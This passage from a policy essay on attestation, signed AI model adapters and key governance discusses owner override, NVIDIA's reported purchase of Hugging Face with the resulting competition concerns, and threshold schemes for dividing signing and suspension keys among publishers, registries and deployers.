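Defenders replied that the chip only measured and reported, and that owners could switch it off or use it themselves to detect tampering. These replies are sound but incomplete, because being able to switch the chip off means little if a bank, an employer or an adapter's publisher refuses to deal with anyone who does.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override, which would let the owner, but not malware, make the chip report any software the owner chose. A website could then no longer effectively require a particular browser, because the owner could always claim to be using it.

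Owner override would suit origin binding, because a deployer has no reason to lie to itself and letting it approve a component that the platform has rejected does little harm. It would defeat the purpose of deployment binding, because the owner could falsely claim to be running the approved software and copy the adapter. The old objection is therefore strongest against attested licences, where a publisher has to justify taking control from the machine's owner.

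### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

In early September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. According to NVIDIA figures reported in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the hub, and they have shared at least 3 million models. NVIDIA already signs its own models and skills, and it makes graphics cards that can attest to what they are running. If the deal closes, the same company would also run the main hub.

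NVIDIA expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by NDTV (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Such questions are routine in large mergers and don't mean that the department will act. Competition authorities in several countries had already opened inquiries into NVIDIA, but Kirkwood (2025) found in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that these inquiries had largely stalled.

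The merger could improve security. Hugging Face had almost no valid signatures when researchers last counted, in 2023, and NVIDIA has the tools and experience to change that. If Hugging Face signed every upload and blocked bad adapters by default, it would protect far more people than NVIDIA's own catalogue does.

It could also give NVIDIA a way to favour its own products. The hub could, for example, offer encrypted adapters that unlock only on NVIDIA graphics cards and defend the restriction as a security measure. There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans this. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' models, clouds and hardware and not to require NVIDIA chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

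That promise covers the most obvious abuse, but not the loss of independent checks. A deployer can now compare a signature from a publisher, a record from a hub and evidence from a chip maker, and an attacker may have to deceive all three. If one company supplies all three checks, a single break-in or policy change could affect them all. Regulators could ask NVIDIA to keep the hub's signing keys under separate control and to accept other makers' attestation on equal terms.

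### Dividing the keys

No single party should hold every key, because admitting, unlocking and blocking a component carry different risks. The deployer should make the final decision about which components its own hosts admit. It can follow a registry's decisions by default, as long as it can add a publisher the registry has rejected or refuse one the registry has approved.

The publisher has the best claim to the key that unlocks a paid adapter. But a law firm that depends on the adapter needs protection in case the publisher goes bankrupt or loses the key. The publisher could split a copy of the key among a group of five so that any three members can recover it, under a contract that lists when they may do so.

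Blocking a component should be easier than admitting one, since a mistaken block usually does less harm than a malicious component and is easier to reverse. With the earlier figures, a registry that lets any two of five people suspend a component would be unable to act only 0.05% of the time. An attacker would have a 2.3% chance of holding enough keys to suspend honest components. That is too high for a permanent ban but tolerable for a suspension that ends after three days unless a third person confirms it. The registry should also publish its reason for each suspension, so that the publisher can dispute it and deployers can decide whether to apply the suspension.
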